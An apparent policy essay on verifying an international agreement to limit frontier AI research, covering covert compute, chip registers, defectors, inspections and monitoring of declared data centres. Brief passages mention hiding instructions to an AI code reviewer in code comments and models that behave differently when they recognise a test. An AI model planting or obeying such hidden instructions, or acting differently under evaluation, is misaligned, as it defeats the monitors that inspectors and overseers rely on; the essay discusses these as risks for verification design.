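On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. According to Liang's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (2026), the United States had never before directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. DiNanno said China had also prepared tests with yields in the hundreds of tons, and had hidden explosions by setting them off in large underground cavities. The State Department's compliance report of April 2025 had not mentioned any such testing, according to TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*.

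The head of the treaty's monitoring organisation replied the same day that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion on the date of the alleged test (Floyd, 2026, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*). The network can reliably identify explosions of about 500 tons or more.

On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an American assistant secretary of state, said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event from around China's Lop Nur test site, about 450 miles away. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion, according to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). A second statement from Floyd (2026) said that the network had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart, and that its data alone could not establish their cause with confidence. Floyd's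 coordinates for the two events are almost 60 kilometres apart, although such estimates can be rough for events this small. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found one signal that could fit an explosion or a natural earthquake, and could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

American officials have since put the explosion at 10 tons. Liang cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies, which estimated that a cavity in rock can make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller. A 300-ton test would then look like one of 7.5 to 15 tons, far below what the network can reliably identify. So the readings fit a muffled nuclear test, a much smaller explosion or a minor earthquake. The same study found that tests under 100 tons could help with weapon safety and simple low-yield designs, and that larger ones could help a country improve its warheads.

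Beijing called the charge groundless and said Washington wanted a pretext for its own tests. Trump had promised the previous October to resume them. The Washington Examiner's *US accuses China of secret nuclear testing* noted that the accusation also came in the week New START expired, while the administration was trying to bring China into a new nuclear agreement. The United States might well have evidence it has not released. Nobody outside the two governments can tell from the public evidence whether China broke its promise.

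Inspectors cannot visit the site until the treaty enters into force. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) cites a CNN report that the two governments had discussed visiting each other's test sites or weapons laboratories. Chinese officials denied proposing any visits. On 30 September the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its detection of small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). A week later Yeaw told diplomats that the treaty's monitoring could not verify a total ban.

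An AI agreement could have the same problem if it banned experiments too small for its inspectors to detect. A suspicious government could then make accusations that an honest one could not disprove. Negotiators could set the limit near the smallest experiment inspectors can detect, or allow visits to settle doubtful cases. Those visits would need to be available from the first day.

### What gave the violations away

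| Violation | Began | Outsiders had strong evidence | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet germ weapons | 1972, when Moscow signed the ban | 1989 | A defector |
| Iraq's bomb programme | Early 1980s | 1991 | Inspections after a lost war |
| Iraq's concealed germ weapons | 1991 | 1995 | Import records, then a defector |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | About 1979 | 1983 | Satellites |
| Russia's 9M729 missile | Late 2000s | About 2013 | Intelligence that remains secret |
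| Iran's secret nuclear work | Before 2000 | 2002 | An exiled opposition group |

Satellites worked well for detecting the radar because it was enormous and stayed in one place. They had also photographed Soviet biological sites, but they could not see the fermenters inside, and a fermenter for weapons looks like one for medicine. Outsiders learned about laboratory work mostly from people who talked, with additional clues from imports and accidents. Satellites would probably struggle to find hidden AI research too, unless it needs a large building and a great deal of electricity.

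Informants are an unreliable source. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, had tens of thousands of employees but produced no senior defector until Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989. The Soviet Union rarely let such people travel, and he escaped during a trip to France. False claims by Curveball, an Iraqi informant, helped to start the Iraq War. Information from Hussein Kamel, who defected from Iraq in 1995, was valuable partly because inspectors could compare it with documents and import records. A defector from an AI laboratory would be much more useful if inspectors could check the defector's story against existing records of chips and electricity.

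The dates in the table probably make detection look quicker than it usually is, because a violation that has stayed secret for 30 years is not listed. There may be few such violations, but it is impossible to tell from these cases.

Finding a violation did not guarantee a quick response. British and American leaders held back over Biopreparat because they needed Gorbachev's cooperation on other matters. Protests over the 9M729 missile did not change Russia's behaviour, and Russia may have valued the missile more than a treaty it had long complained about. Pressure over the Krasnoyarsk radar worked better. Washington refused to conclude a new treaty on long-range nuclear weapons until the radar came down, and Gorbachev, who needed to cut military spending, wanted the treaty more than the radar.

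## Hidden AI research: what it needs and how it might be found

A covert AI project could be as conspicuous as the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk or as well hidden as the Soviet germ laboratories, depending on its size. A frontier training run needs a very large building full of chips and as much electricity as a town, but many of the experiments that improve training methods need only one server and a few people who know what to try.

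### Eight chips or a hundred thousand

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 improvements in training methods used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Barnett worked out how many operations and how much hardware were used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each improvement. About half of the improvements would have been possible with eight H100-equivalents or fewer. Roughly 10^21 FLOP per improvement, the compute that trained OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, would also have been enough for about half. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, was developed in experiments that used 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight much older chips.

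An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and 40 per cent of that is a realistic working rate. At that rate, eight of them perform 10^21 operations in about four days. With the rest of the server, they draw roughly 10 kilowatts, which an ordinary office can supply. A training run of 10^26 operations would take 100,000 such chips about a month. The chips alone would draw 70 megawatts, and the servers, networking and cooling would bring the total to roughly 150 megawatts.

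Owning eight chips might not even be illegal. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues allows anyone to keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites, partly because inspectors would struggle to find smaller groups. To prove a violation, an inspector who found eight chips in a university basement would still have to show what someone had run on them.

Barnett's figures probably understate how much compute a research programme uses. They come from published papers, which often leave out failed experiments, and they exclude later tests of whether a method holds up in larger models. If a team spends 20 times as much compute on failures as on the experiment that works, each success takes about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. That is still a small project, which would occupy eight H100s for eleven weeks or a hundred of them for six days.

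The requirements have also been growing. Some of the improvements date from 2016 or 2017, and among those that needed appreciable compute, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continued, the typical improvement of 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s. But most of these papers came from teams with plenty of chips and little reason to economise. A team with few chips could stop unpromising experiments sooner and look for methods that suit small machines. The list also covers only pretraining methods that appeared in open models, so it gives little idea of how much compute reinforcement learning research needs or how much the closed American laboratories use.

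### Discoveries that pay off at scale

A method that takes little compute to discover may be of little use without a large cluster. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that language model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to match its original performance. Most gave less than a twofold gain. Even after adding other improvements from published research, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scale.

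Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gains to two changes that become more valuable as training runs grow. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which was about 8 times as efficient in their smaller comparison and 29 times in a larger one. By extrapolation, the advantage would be about 350 times at the scale of 2023. The other was a better rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training data. Together, the two changes make up 88 per cent of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. Their largest models had fewer than 30 million weights, while frontier models have hundreds of billions or more, so the figure of 350 relies on a very long extrapolation.

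The Transformer is also on Barnett's list. Its inventors needed only one machine, but most of the benefit went to companies with thousands of chips. A small covert team might make an equally important discovery without recognizing its importance. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites engineers at AI companies who say that many ideas do well in small experiments but badly in large ones. To find out which of its ideas work at large scale, a covert team would need more chips, which would make it easier to find.

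This protection may be weaker than it looks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found methods that favour large scale because their companies kept buying more chips. Researchers limited to small machines might find different methods.

A covert team could also save its ideas and, if the government later abandoned the agreement, test them all in the large data centres that the government had declared and kept within the rules. Inspectors who had counted every chip in the country would have had no warning of how fast AI research could then advance.

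### Who could do the work

Frontier research also needs people with rare skills. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000, of whom a few hundred may be critical. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge. Scher estimates that, overall, tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier development. Individual projects involve far fewer people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 529 to Llama 3. The DeepSeek-V3 paper lists 199 authors.

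An intelligence service could track much of a group that size. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring the jobs of people who used to do restricted research. They cite the International Science and Technology Center, which governments set up in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. A well-known researcher who stopped publishing and had no visible job would attract attention. A government could avoid some of that attention by recruiting young people unknown abroad, though they would take longer to produce anything.

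Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, because most people obey the law and investors would leave, but calls the figure speculative. The estimate is most plausible for companies and academics who fear the police. A state running a secret project controls the police, and could hire people who had lost their jobs because of the ban.

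Using AI systems to do research would reduce the number of people who could reveal a hidden project. If models write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results, a project that once needed 500 people might need 50. Scher expects that, with sufficiently capable systems, most AI research would need only compute. Baker and colleagues think some people would remain, such as the officials in charge and the staff who build and maintain the data centre. But a technician who replaces failed chips may not know what the chips are being used to compute.

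A project that replaces researchers with AI needs chips to run the AI, so its electricity use may reveal it. Nobody knows how large this effect would be, and small models can run on consumer hardware. Baker and colleagues also suggest requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A government could remove that training from its own copies, but it would need people to do so, and they would then know about the violation.

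### Missing chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) counts 20.2 million AI chips produced, of which outsiders can trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Outsiders could probably trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Some chips are probably included in both figures, since smuggled chips are hard to trace.

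A million chips would be enough for ten clusters of 100,000 or for 125,000 groups of eight. *How to Catch a GPU* uses the million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, not as an estimate of how many chips are hidden. Many of them may belong to ordinary businesses that no investigator has asked. A register would have to be extremely thorough to show whether anyone is hiding chips, because one that covered 99 per cent of the 20.2 million would still miss about 200,000.

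The rules against smuggling chips into China are American, so the owners of smuggled chips may be using them openly there. If foreign inspectors arrived, those owners would have a reason to hide the chips even if they had never done forbidden research. An amnesty for anyone who declared smuggled chips by a certain date would leave inspectors with fewer innocent owners to investigate.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards and relying less on searches for secret data centres. Only a few factories can make the most advanced chips, while better distributed training methods increasingly let scattered sites work as one. This is a good plan for imported chips, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced logic chips, and sellers' records show who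 bought the AI chips that contain them.

Chips from Chinese factories are harder to account for because the government under inspection would have authority over the factory, the buyer and the sales records. Inspectors could watch new production from the day the agreement began, but they would have to take some earlier records on trust or compare them with what the factory could have made from its equipment and supplies.

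### How large a site could stay hidden

The table is based on the same working rate as before and about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling. The judgements in the last column are from Scher and colleagues, except the one in the bottom row, which is Scher's alone.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Time for 10^21 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP | How hard to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 150 MW | 25 seconds | 1 month | Easy |
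| 10,000 | 15 MW | 4 minutes | 10 months | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | 42 minutes | 8 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 150 kW | 7 hours | 79 years | Starting to be quite difficult |
| 8 | About 10 kW | 4 days | 990 years | "Effectively undetectable" |

*How to Catch a GPU* is more cautious about the top two rows. It says other countries cannot completely rule out a site of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips that a state actively conceals, although a 100,000-chip site would be difficult to hide.

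A large AI data centre needs substations and heavy transmission lines and gives off heat that infrared cameras can detect, but it is difficult to tell apart from other buildings. China had 633 large and very large data centres in 2023, along with 60 AI computing centres and 14 national supercomputing centres, according to Hanso's *More Than Meets the AI* (2025). The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that public lists of data centres vary in completeness and accuracy. Satellite images provide an independent check on them. Other industries also use a great deal of power, so Scher and colleagues would consider inspecting every aluminium smelter to make sure that none had become a data centre.

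Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, describe other traces a hidden site might leave, such as customs records, large payments and unusual demand on the power grid. A determined government can counter each of these by disguising the site, dividing it, paying through front companies or using chips made at home. But these precautions cost money and usually involve more people. One such precaution is to put the data centre under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously investigated whether outsiders could detect one. Baker and colleagues observe that few companies know how to build them, so a government that hired one would add witnesses.

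The sites with about 1,000 chips are the most worrying, because they are large enough for serious research and might escape notice. With current methods, a site of that size would need eight years for a 10^26 FLOP run. If training methods improved threefold a year, the rate Barnett cites, a team that waited two years could get the same result in about eleven months. At the sixfold rate estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, it would need less than three months. Gundlach's experiments suggest that improvement at that scale would be slower. Either way, inspectors need to find smaller sites if the ban on research is failing, and one reason to look for them is to check whether it is.

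### Informants and spies

Inspectors looking for a project with a few hundred chips or fewer would rely mostly on information from people. Scher's June 2026 paper lists 28 ways to check compliance with a research ban and ranks whistleblowers and intelligence highest for finding covert projects, followed by interviews and then searches. Scher works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Scher's admission that small clusters are practically undetectable is more credible because it is awkward for that cause.

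Scher proposes anonymous channels for whistleblowers, large rewards, and asylum for them and their families. One model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues also forbids retaliation and cancels any contract that would keep an employee silent.

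Most of these protections do little without independent courts. An American engineer fired for reporting a violation can sue, but a Chinese engineer who told foreigners about a state project could be charged with spying and tried by judges who answer to the Party. A reward would not help an engineer in prison, and a ban on retaliation would have to be enforced by the same government that was retaliating. Asylum could still help, but only for people who can leave the country, and they may have parents or children who cannot.

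As a partial solution, Baker and colleagues propose that relevant employees of AI organisations regularly visit a building that the inspectors control, each for the same length of time, and talk in private. The security service would know who had gone in but not who had said anything. This seems promising for declared laboratories, but the staff of a covert project would not be on the visitors' list. Some of their former colleagues might be, and inspectors could also compare the list with the names on published papers to see who was missing. Baker and colleagues concede that a state might still hide a project by choosing loyal people and telling each of them very little.

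Informants need to know that their work is forbidden, and Pasechnik did not learn this until he had defected. Scher recommends that inspectors brief researchers on the rules, and that national leaders declare publicly that covert work is an offence even when a superior orders it. Xi would lose little by making such a statement if he meant to comply, and if he did not, it would give his scientists a reason to doubt their orders. Informants may also make things up, as Curveball did, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only for claims that inspectors can confirm independently.

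Intelligence agencies are probably the best hope of finding a covert project in a closed state, because they do not need the government's permission or the protection of its courts. They can intercept messages, follow payments for chips and salaries, break into networks and recruit insiders. Watching a known laboratory is much easier than finding an unknown one. Scher thinks AI research is harder to detect than earlier secret weapons programmes, because the only bulky things it needs are chips and data centres, and it does not need many of them.

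Repression also makes this work harder. A Chinese agency can learn much about American laboratories from newspapers, lawsuits and job advertisements, while an American agency must gather much of the same information about China secretly. Anyone in China who helps it risks prison or worse. Even when an agency finds something, it may not want to show its evidence, as happened with Russia's 9M729 missile. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies. Smaller countries in an AI agreement would likewise depend on the United States and China to detect each other's violations.

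### Interviews and searches

Being interviewed takes less courage than whistleblowing, because inspectors choose whom to see, so nobody has to volunteer. Inspectors can question researchers separately and compare their answers with each other and with the records. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at the sites they visit.

The draft agreement would allow a researcher's own government to oversee the interview, to prevent misconduct by the inspectors. In China, an official's presence would keep researchers from speaking freely, which would defeat most of the purpose of the interview. Baker and colleagues mention interviewers from third countries, who could ease the worry about misconduct without an official present. Researchers could speak more freely in interviews abroad, like those the Security Council authorised for Iraqi scientists, but Beijing would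 be reluctant to let its best researchers travel, since some might not come back.

A frightened witness can also lie. Scher lists lie detectors as a possible aid but acknowledges that scientists have not established that they are reliable. Interviews are more likely to uncover violations through small contradictions, for example when an engineer who is unaware of any violation describes a cluster that is missing from the declarations.

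Searches of files and computers could provide firmer proof. Researchers usually write down what they have tried, so a search may uncover forbidden work that a count of chips would miss. But a judge who answers to the government is unlikely to order a search of that government's secret project. Scher suggests using an international judge whom the host country has accepted, or short-notice inspections that the host has no right to refuse.

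The draft agreement gives inspectors access within 24 hours, and allows officials to watch the site and search anyone leaving it in the meantime. However, every challenge inspection needs a consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so each could block an inspection on its own territory. The chemical convention's untested procedure is better in this respect, because no single member can stop an inspection.

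The draft also allows no more than 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. Suppose inspectors knew only that a covert project was using one of China's 633 large data centres. Visiting 20 at random would give them a 3 per cent chance of finding it. If intelligence narrowed the list to 40, the chance would rise to 50 per cent. A team with eight chips would not need to be in a data centre, and inspectors would be unlikely to find it unless someone told them where it was.

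### One defector in sixteen years

The Soviet germ programme gives a very rough idea of how often people leave a secret project and talk. Biopreparat had some 30,000 employees and was about 16 years old when Pasechnik became its first senior defector. That is one defection in 480,000 person-years, or about two per million person-years. At that rate, a covert AI project with 500 staff would have a 0.1 per cent chance of losing a senior defector in any year, and about a 1 per cent chance over ten years.

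This calculation treats every employee as someone who could have exposed the programme, but at the virus institute Vector only 30 of the 4,200 staff were cleared to know its real purpose. If the proportion was the same throughout Biopreparat, about 210 people were cleared to know. In a 500-person AI project, most of the researchers would probably understand what they were working on, so 210 may be a better basis for comparison. The table shows how much this choice changes the result. Its last column uses a 25 per cent chance of detection, the level needed to deter cheating in the easier of the game-theory examples.

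| Biopreparat staff who could have exposed it | Defections per million person-years | Chance per year in a 500-person project | Years to reach a 25% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30,000 | 2 | 0.1% | About 280 |
| One in ten, or 3,000 | 21 | 1% | About 28 |
| About 210, the cleared share at Vector | 290 | 14% | About 2 |

The bottom row is probably too optimistic, because many people without clearance had guessed the truth and did not defect. All three rows also rest on a single defection. By the usual statistical formula, the true rate could be anywhere from about one-fortieth of the estimate to nearly six times it. The comparison leaves out secret programmes that never produced a defector, which makes defection look more common than it is.

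AI researchers may be more willing to reveal secret work than Soviet biologists were. Many have studied or worked abroad, where they have friends and could find well-paid jobs. Some believe that advanced AI could escape human control, and might see exposing a project as protecting their own country. They could also check more easily whether their work was legal, if their government had published the agreement.

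Other differences make an AI project easier to hide. Governments can now track people through phones, payments and cameras far more closely than the KGB could. Writing code feels less sinister than growing anthrax, and researchers who believe their country is in a race may be proud of the work. An AI project might also need only two or three years, which gives researchers with doubts less time to come forward. If AI systems allowed 50 people to do the work of 500, the yearly chances in the table would fall to about a tenth.

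Baker and colleagues regard whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence as largely independent ways of catching a violation. If each had a 10 per cent chance of exposing a project and they were fully independent, the combined chance would be about 27 per cent. But in an authoritarian state the same security service approves the project's staff, prepares them for interviews and hunts for foreign agents. A service that is good at one of these jobs is probably good at the others, so the combined chance could be much closer to 10 per cent.

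Negotiators could try to improve the odds of discovering hidden research by asking for a guarantee that AI researchers can travel abroad with their families, which the Soviet Union rarely allowed. More researchers would then have an opportunity to defect. Other governments could check fairly easily whether Beijing honoured the guarantee, because universities and conference organisers would notice if invited researchers stopped turning up.

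## Monitoring declared laboratories and chips

Most of a country's compute would be at declared sites, which inspectors already know about. Inspectors would have to find out what the chips there were doing, rather than search for them.

### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher and colleagues have written the most detailed proposal. Their draft agreement would have the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. They think the halt might have to last for decades, so their draft is much stricter than the slowdown that company leaders called for in 2026. It sorts training runs by size:

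| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Inspectors must approve the run in advance and may monitor it |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medical technology |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden, with the same possible exceptions |

DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the upper limit would stop developers from training models as large as some they already have. Scher and colleagues set the limit low partly to allow for improvements in algorithms.

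Before a medium-sized training run, the developer would hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the operations needed. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list, and the run could start only if both sides agreed in writing. The coalition's technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

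This would give each government a good deal of power over the other's industry. A Chinese inspector could read an American company's training code and block the training run, and an American inspector could do the same in China. The draft forbids inspectors from removing data from the site, but they could still remember the code they had read.

Each government on the Executive Council could veto challenge inspections and the technical body's decisions, so an accused government could block a finding that it had broken the agreement. Scher and colleagues deal with this by having the United States and China each run its own verification effort, with full access to everything the technical body collects. In practice the two countries would monitor each other, and each could draw its own conclusions without waiting for the Council.

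The research rules cover work on better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many sites, more efficient AI chips and better ways to make them. Officials would decide which of this research to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. Governments would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal if it did not make AI more capable in general.

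In an emergency, the head of the technical body could move these boundaries immediately, for up to thirty days without the Council's approval. That would help the rules keep up with the technology, but a scientist's project could become illegal after it had begun.

### Counting chips and checking their work

Checking a data centre would start with counting its chips. Under the draft, governments would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities and register its chips by type, location and serial number. They would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had overseen their destruction, so that nobody could report chips as scrap and use them elsewhere. The IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals for comparable work at nuclear sites.

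The operator would then declare what the chips had been doing. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a simple formula for how much compute a customer has used:

compute = peak speed × share of peak speed achieved × seconds in use × number of chips

A customer who rents 2,000 H100s for 30 days and runs them at 40 per cent of their peak speed uses about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the draft's upper limit. If the customer split the work equally among three cloud companies, each would see only 7 × 10^23 FLOP, so the companies would need to compare records. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, by Seferis and Fist, concludes that customers who split their work this way can probably be caught. But it relies on cloud companies to do the detecting, and a company acting on its government's orders might help the customer instead.

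Inspectors also need records that the operator cannot rewrite. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes fitting a device called a network tap to every data cable between a cluster and the outside world. The tap computes a hash of the data, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the data. Inspectors keep the hashes while the operator keeps the data. If inspectors later ask for a sample, the operator cannot pass off a false record, because its hash would not match.

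The next step is to repeat some of the work. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a system that governments could fit to existing data centres fairly quickly. Inspectors choose random samples of it, and the operator loads the original data into a secure set of computers, which repeat the calculations. Each government supplies computers that it trusts, and the two sides compare results. The inspectors receive only a short report in a format agreed beforehand. According to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, the only equipment that both sides would have to trust is some simple analog parts that both can inspect.

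Random sampling is good at exposing large frauds but would probably miss a small forbidden experiment. If an operator has falsified one record in a hundred, 300 samples have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false record. But suppose that a data centre with 100,000 chips uses eight of them for four days on a forbidden experiment and records the work as customer service. The experiment takes up about one part in 94,000 of the centre's work for the month, so 300 samples have only a 0.3 per cent chance of finding it. Inspectors would need about 65,000 samples for an even chance. An experiment of this size would have been enough to develop many of the improvements that Barnett studied.

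Repeating declared work also does not show whether the chips did undeclared work. Inspectors could look for it by comparing the electricity a data centre used with what the declared work should have needed. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) explains why this leaves a margin of doubt. If the declared work occupies 80 per cent of a data centre's capacity, and inspectors can predict its energy use only to within 10 per cent, the operator can hide extra work equal to about 8 per cent of capacity. If each hidden calculation needs only half as much energy as a declared one, the figure rises to 16 per cent.

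Inspectors would have less to check if declared chips could only run approved models and all training were banned. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, notes that this could support a complete pause on training, while an agreement that let some training continue would need harder checks. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes one possible tool, a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular answer. Such a proof does not show what neighbouring chips were doing.

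Verification of training is less developed. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue that developers could one day prove facts about a training run without revealing its contents. For now, they say, governments that regulate models by training compute have to rely on what developers report.

### Six layers and how long they would take

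Baker and colleagues group the available methods into six layers, three technical and three that depend on people. Each layer, if fully developed, could provide meaningful evidence of compliance on its own. The development times below come from several other sources.

| Layer | What it does | Main weakness | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep traces of what they have run | A supplier could sabotage them, and insecure chips may need replacing | Two to five years to develop, then one to four to install |
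| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | About a year for simple versions |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare activity with declared work and repeat samples | Researchers have not solved some technical problems | A few years, as part of a full system |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | The number and loyalty of the people in on the secret | Little preparation |
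| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Staff may lie well | Little preparation |
| National intelligence | Agencies intercept messages and recruit sources | Other countries cannot easily check the findings | Already in use |

The figures for chips are from Scher and colleagues, who rely partly on earlier work by Onni Aarne and others. Aarne's group thought that less secure versions might be ready within months, and that replacing existing chips with secure ones could take four years. Scher and colleagues hope that adapting chips already under monitoring could take inspectors one or two years. The one-year estimate for simple taps is from *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, which presents it as a guess.

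In *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), Oxford researchers Harack, Trager and colleagues examined the system as a whole. They assumed difficult conditions, including rapid progress in algorithms and armies that use AI for secret work. They concluded that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort. Their plan requires special verification hardware in every monitored data centre, and a separate data centre that both sides have inspected, where they can check sensitive records without exposing them.

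If training methods kept improving sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given result would fall almost 8,000-fold in five years, and work that once took 100,000 chips would take 13. The trend may well not last that long, but a system built to monitor huge clusters could be out of date by the time it was ready. While engineers were still developing these tools, governments that wanted to rely on them would need to limit research with the cruder methods already available.

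Baker and colleagues also limit their claims to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Their verification layers could give good evidence about a frontier training run, but most of the experiments behind new training methods are far smaller.

### Methods aimed at research

Inspectors can learn more about research from what researchers write than from how much electricity they use. In the June 2026 paper on research bans, Scher suggests having an AI system read all the code at laboratories likely to do restricted research. Inspectors would see only its reports of possible violations, such as a program that contains a new training algorithm. This could cover thousands of small experiments that random sampling would miss.

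AI code review works only if the laboratory submits all its code and the reviewing AI is competent and hard to fool. A programmer could split a new method across several ordinary-looking files or hide instructions to the reviewer in a code comment. The inspected government will also want to know who trained the reviewer, because a system that understands frontier code well enough to judge it could also identify the parts most worth stealing.

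Full-time auditors could notice things that the code doesn't show, such as a team that never discusses its results or a room that only some employees may enter. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. AI auditors would have a harder job, because they would need to understand new research, and laboratory staff could do some of that research at home. Scher therefore also considers installing monitoring software on work computers and having researchers work in secured offices where personal devices are banned.

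Laboratories could also register their research plans in advance. Registration mainly prevents accidental violations and makes deliberate ones harder to excuse. If a researcher registers a plan to reduce a model's errors in medical diagnosis but runs experiments on a general-purpose training method, inspectors can ask why. But honest researchers often change their plans after a surprising result, so inspectors would need to approve changes quickly.

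Models that can do research themselves would need monitoring too. Scher suggests software could scan the requests sent to these models and the answers they return. AI companies already use similar software to detect people asking for help with weapons, but they have never had to prove to a foreign government that the software covers every conversation.

Reviewing large training runs may be the most useful of these methods, because it can limit what a covert project gains even if nobody finds the project. Suppose an agreement still allows runs of 10^26 FLOP, and a secret team with 1,000 H100s discovers a training method that is five times as efficient. The team would need about 19 months to match an ordinary run of that size on its own chips, but only about six days on a declared cluster of 100,000 chips. However, inspectors at the declared cluster would read the code before the run, see an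 unfamiliar method and ask where it came from, so the team could not use the cluster and keep its secret.

This reduces G, the gain from undetected cheating in the game-theory section, without raising the chance of detection. It also works against small experiments, which the other checks mostly miss. The protection ends if the government leaves the agreement and uses its declared clusters as it likes. It is also weaker for discoveries that look ordinary in the code, such as a better choice of training data or a more effective setting for a familiar method. Scher wants inspectors to review training data as well, but acknowledges that forbidden improvements in data would be hard for them to define and detect.

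Inspectors could also test finished models. If models improved while compute and known methods stayed the same, someone probably made a discovery. But researchers cannot yet predict a model's abilities precisely from what went into it, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. A surprising score would therefore only be a reason to investigate.

### What the trials have found

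Larsen and Dean have worked out in detail how an auditor might check the share of compute that a company spends on capabilities research. For every job, the company would log the chip-hours used, the code and data, and the person or program that started it. AI systems and staff would classify the jobs, and the company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. It would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not counted as capabilities research.

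They conclude that this basic scheme is too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies under pressure would look for ways around it. They worry most about research on computers that the company's records don't cover and about capabilities work labelled as something harmless. Both could happen without deliberate lying, since a manager with a limited budget has an incentive to interpret the categories generously.

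Larsen and Dean think auditors could, with further measures, keep the error to about 6 per cent. This is a reasoned estimate, not the result of a trial. If it means 6 per cent of all the company's compute, a company that reported using 15 per cent for capabilities research might be using 21 per cent. A company with a million H100-equivalents could have 60,000 chips' worth of work in the wrong category, enough for a 10^26 FLOP run in about seven weeks. An error of that size might be acceptable in a scheme meant to slow companies down, but it would be far too large for enforcing a ban.

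Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any limit on the inputs to AI research would need such reports, unless governments turned off the chips. Without the reports, a company could obey the limit on the computers auditors saw and ignore it on the rest.

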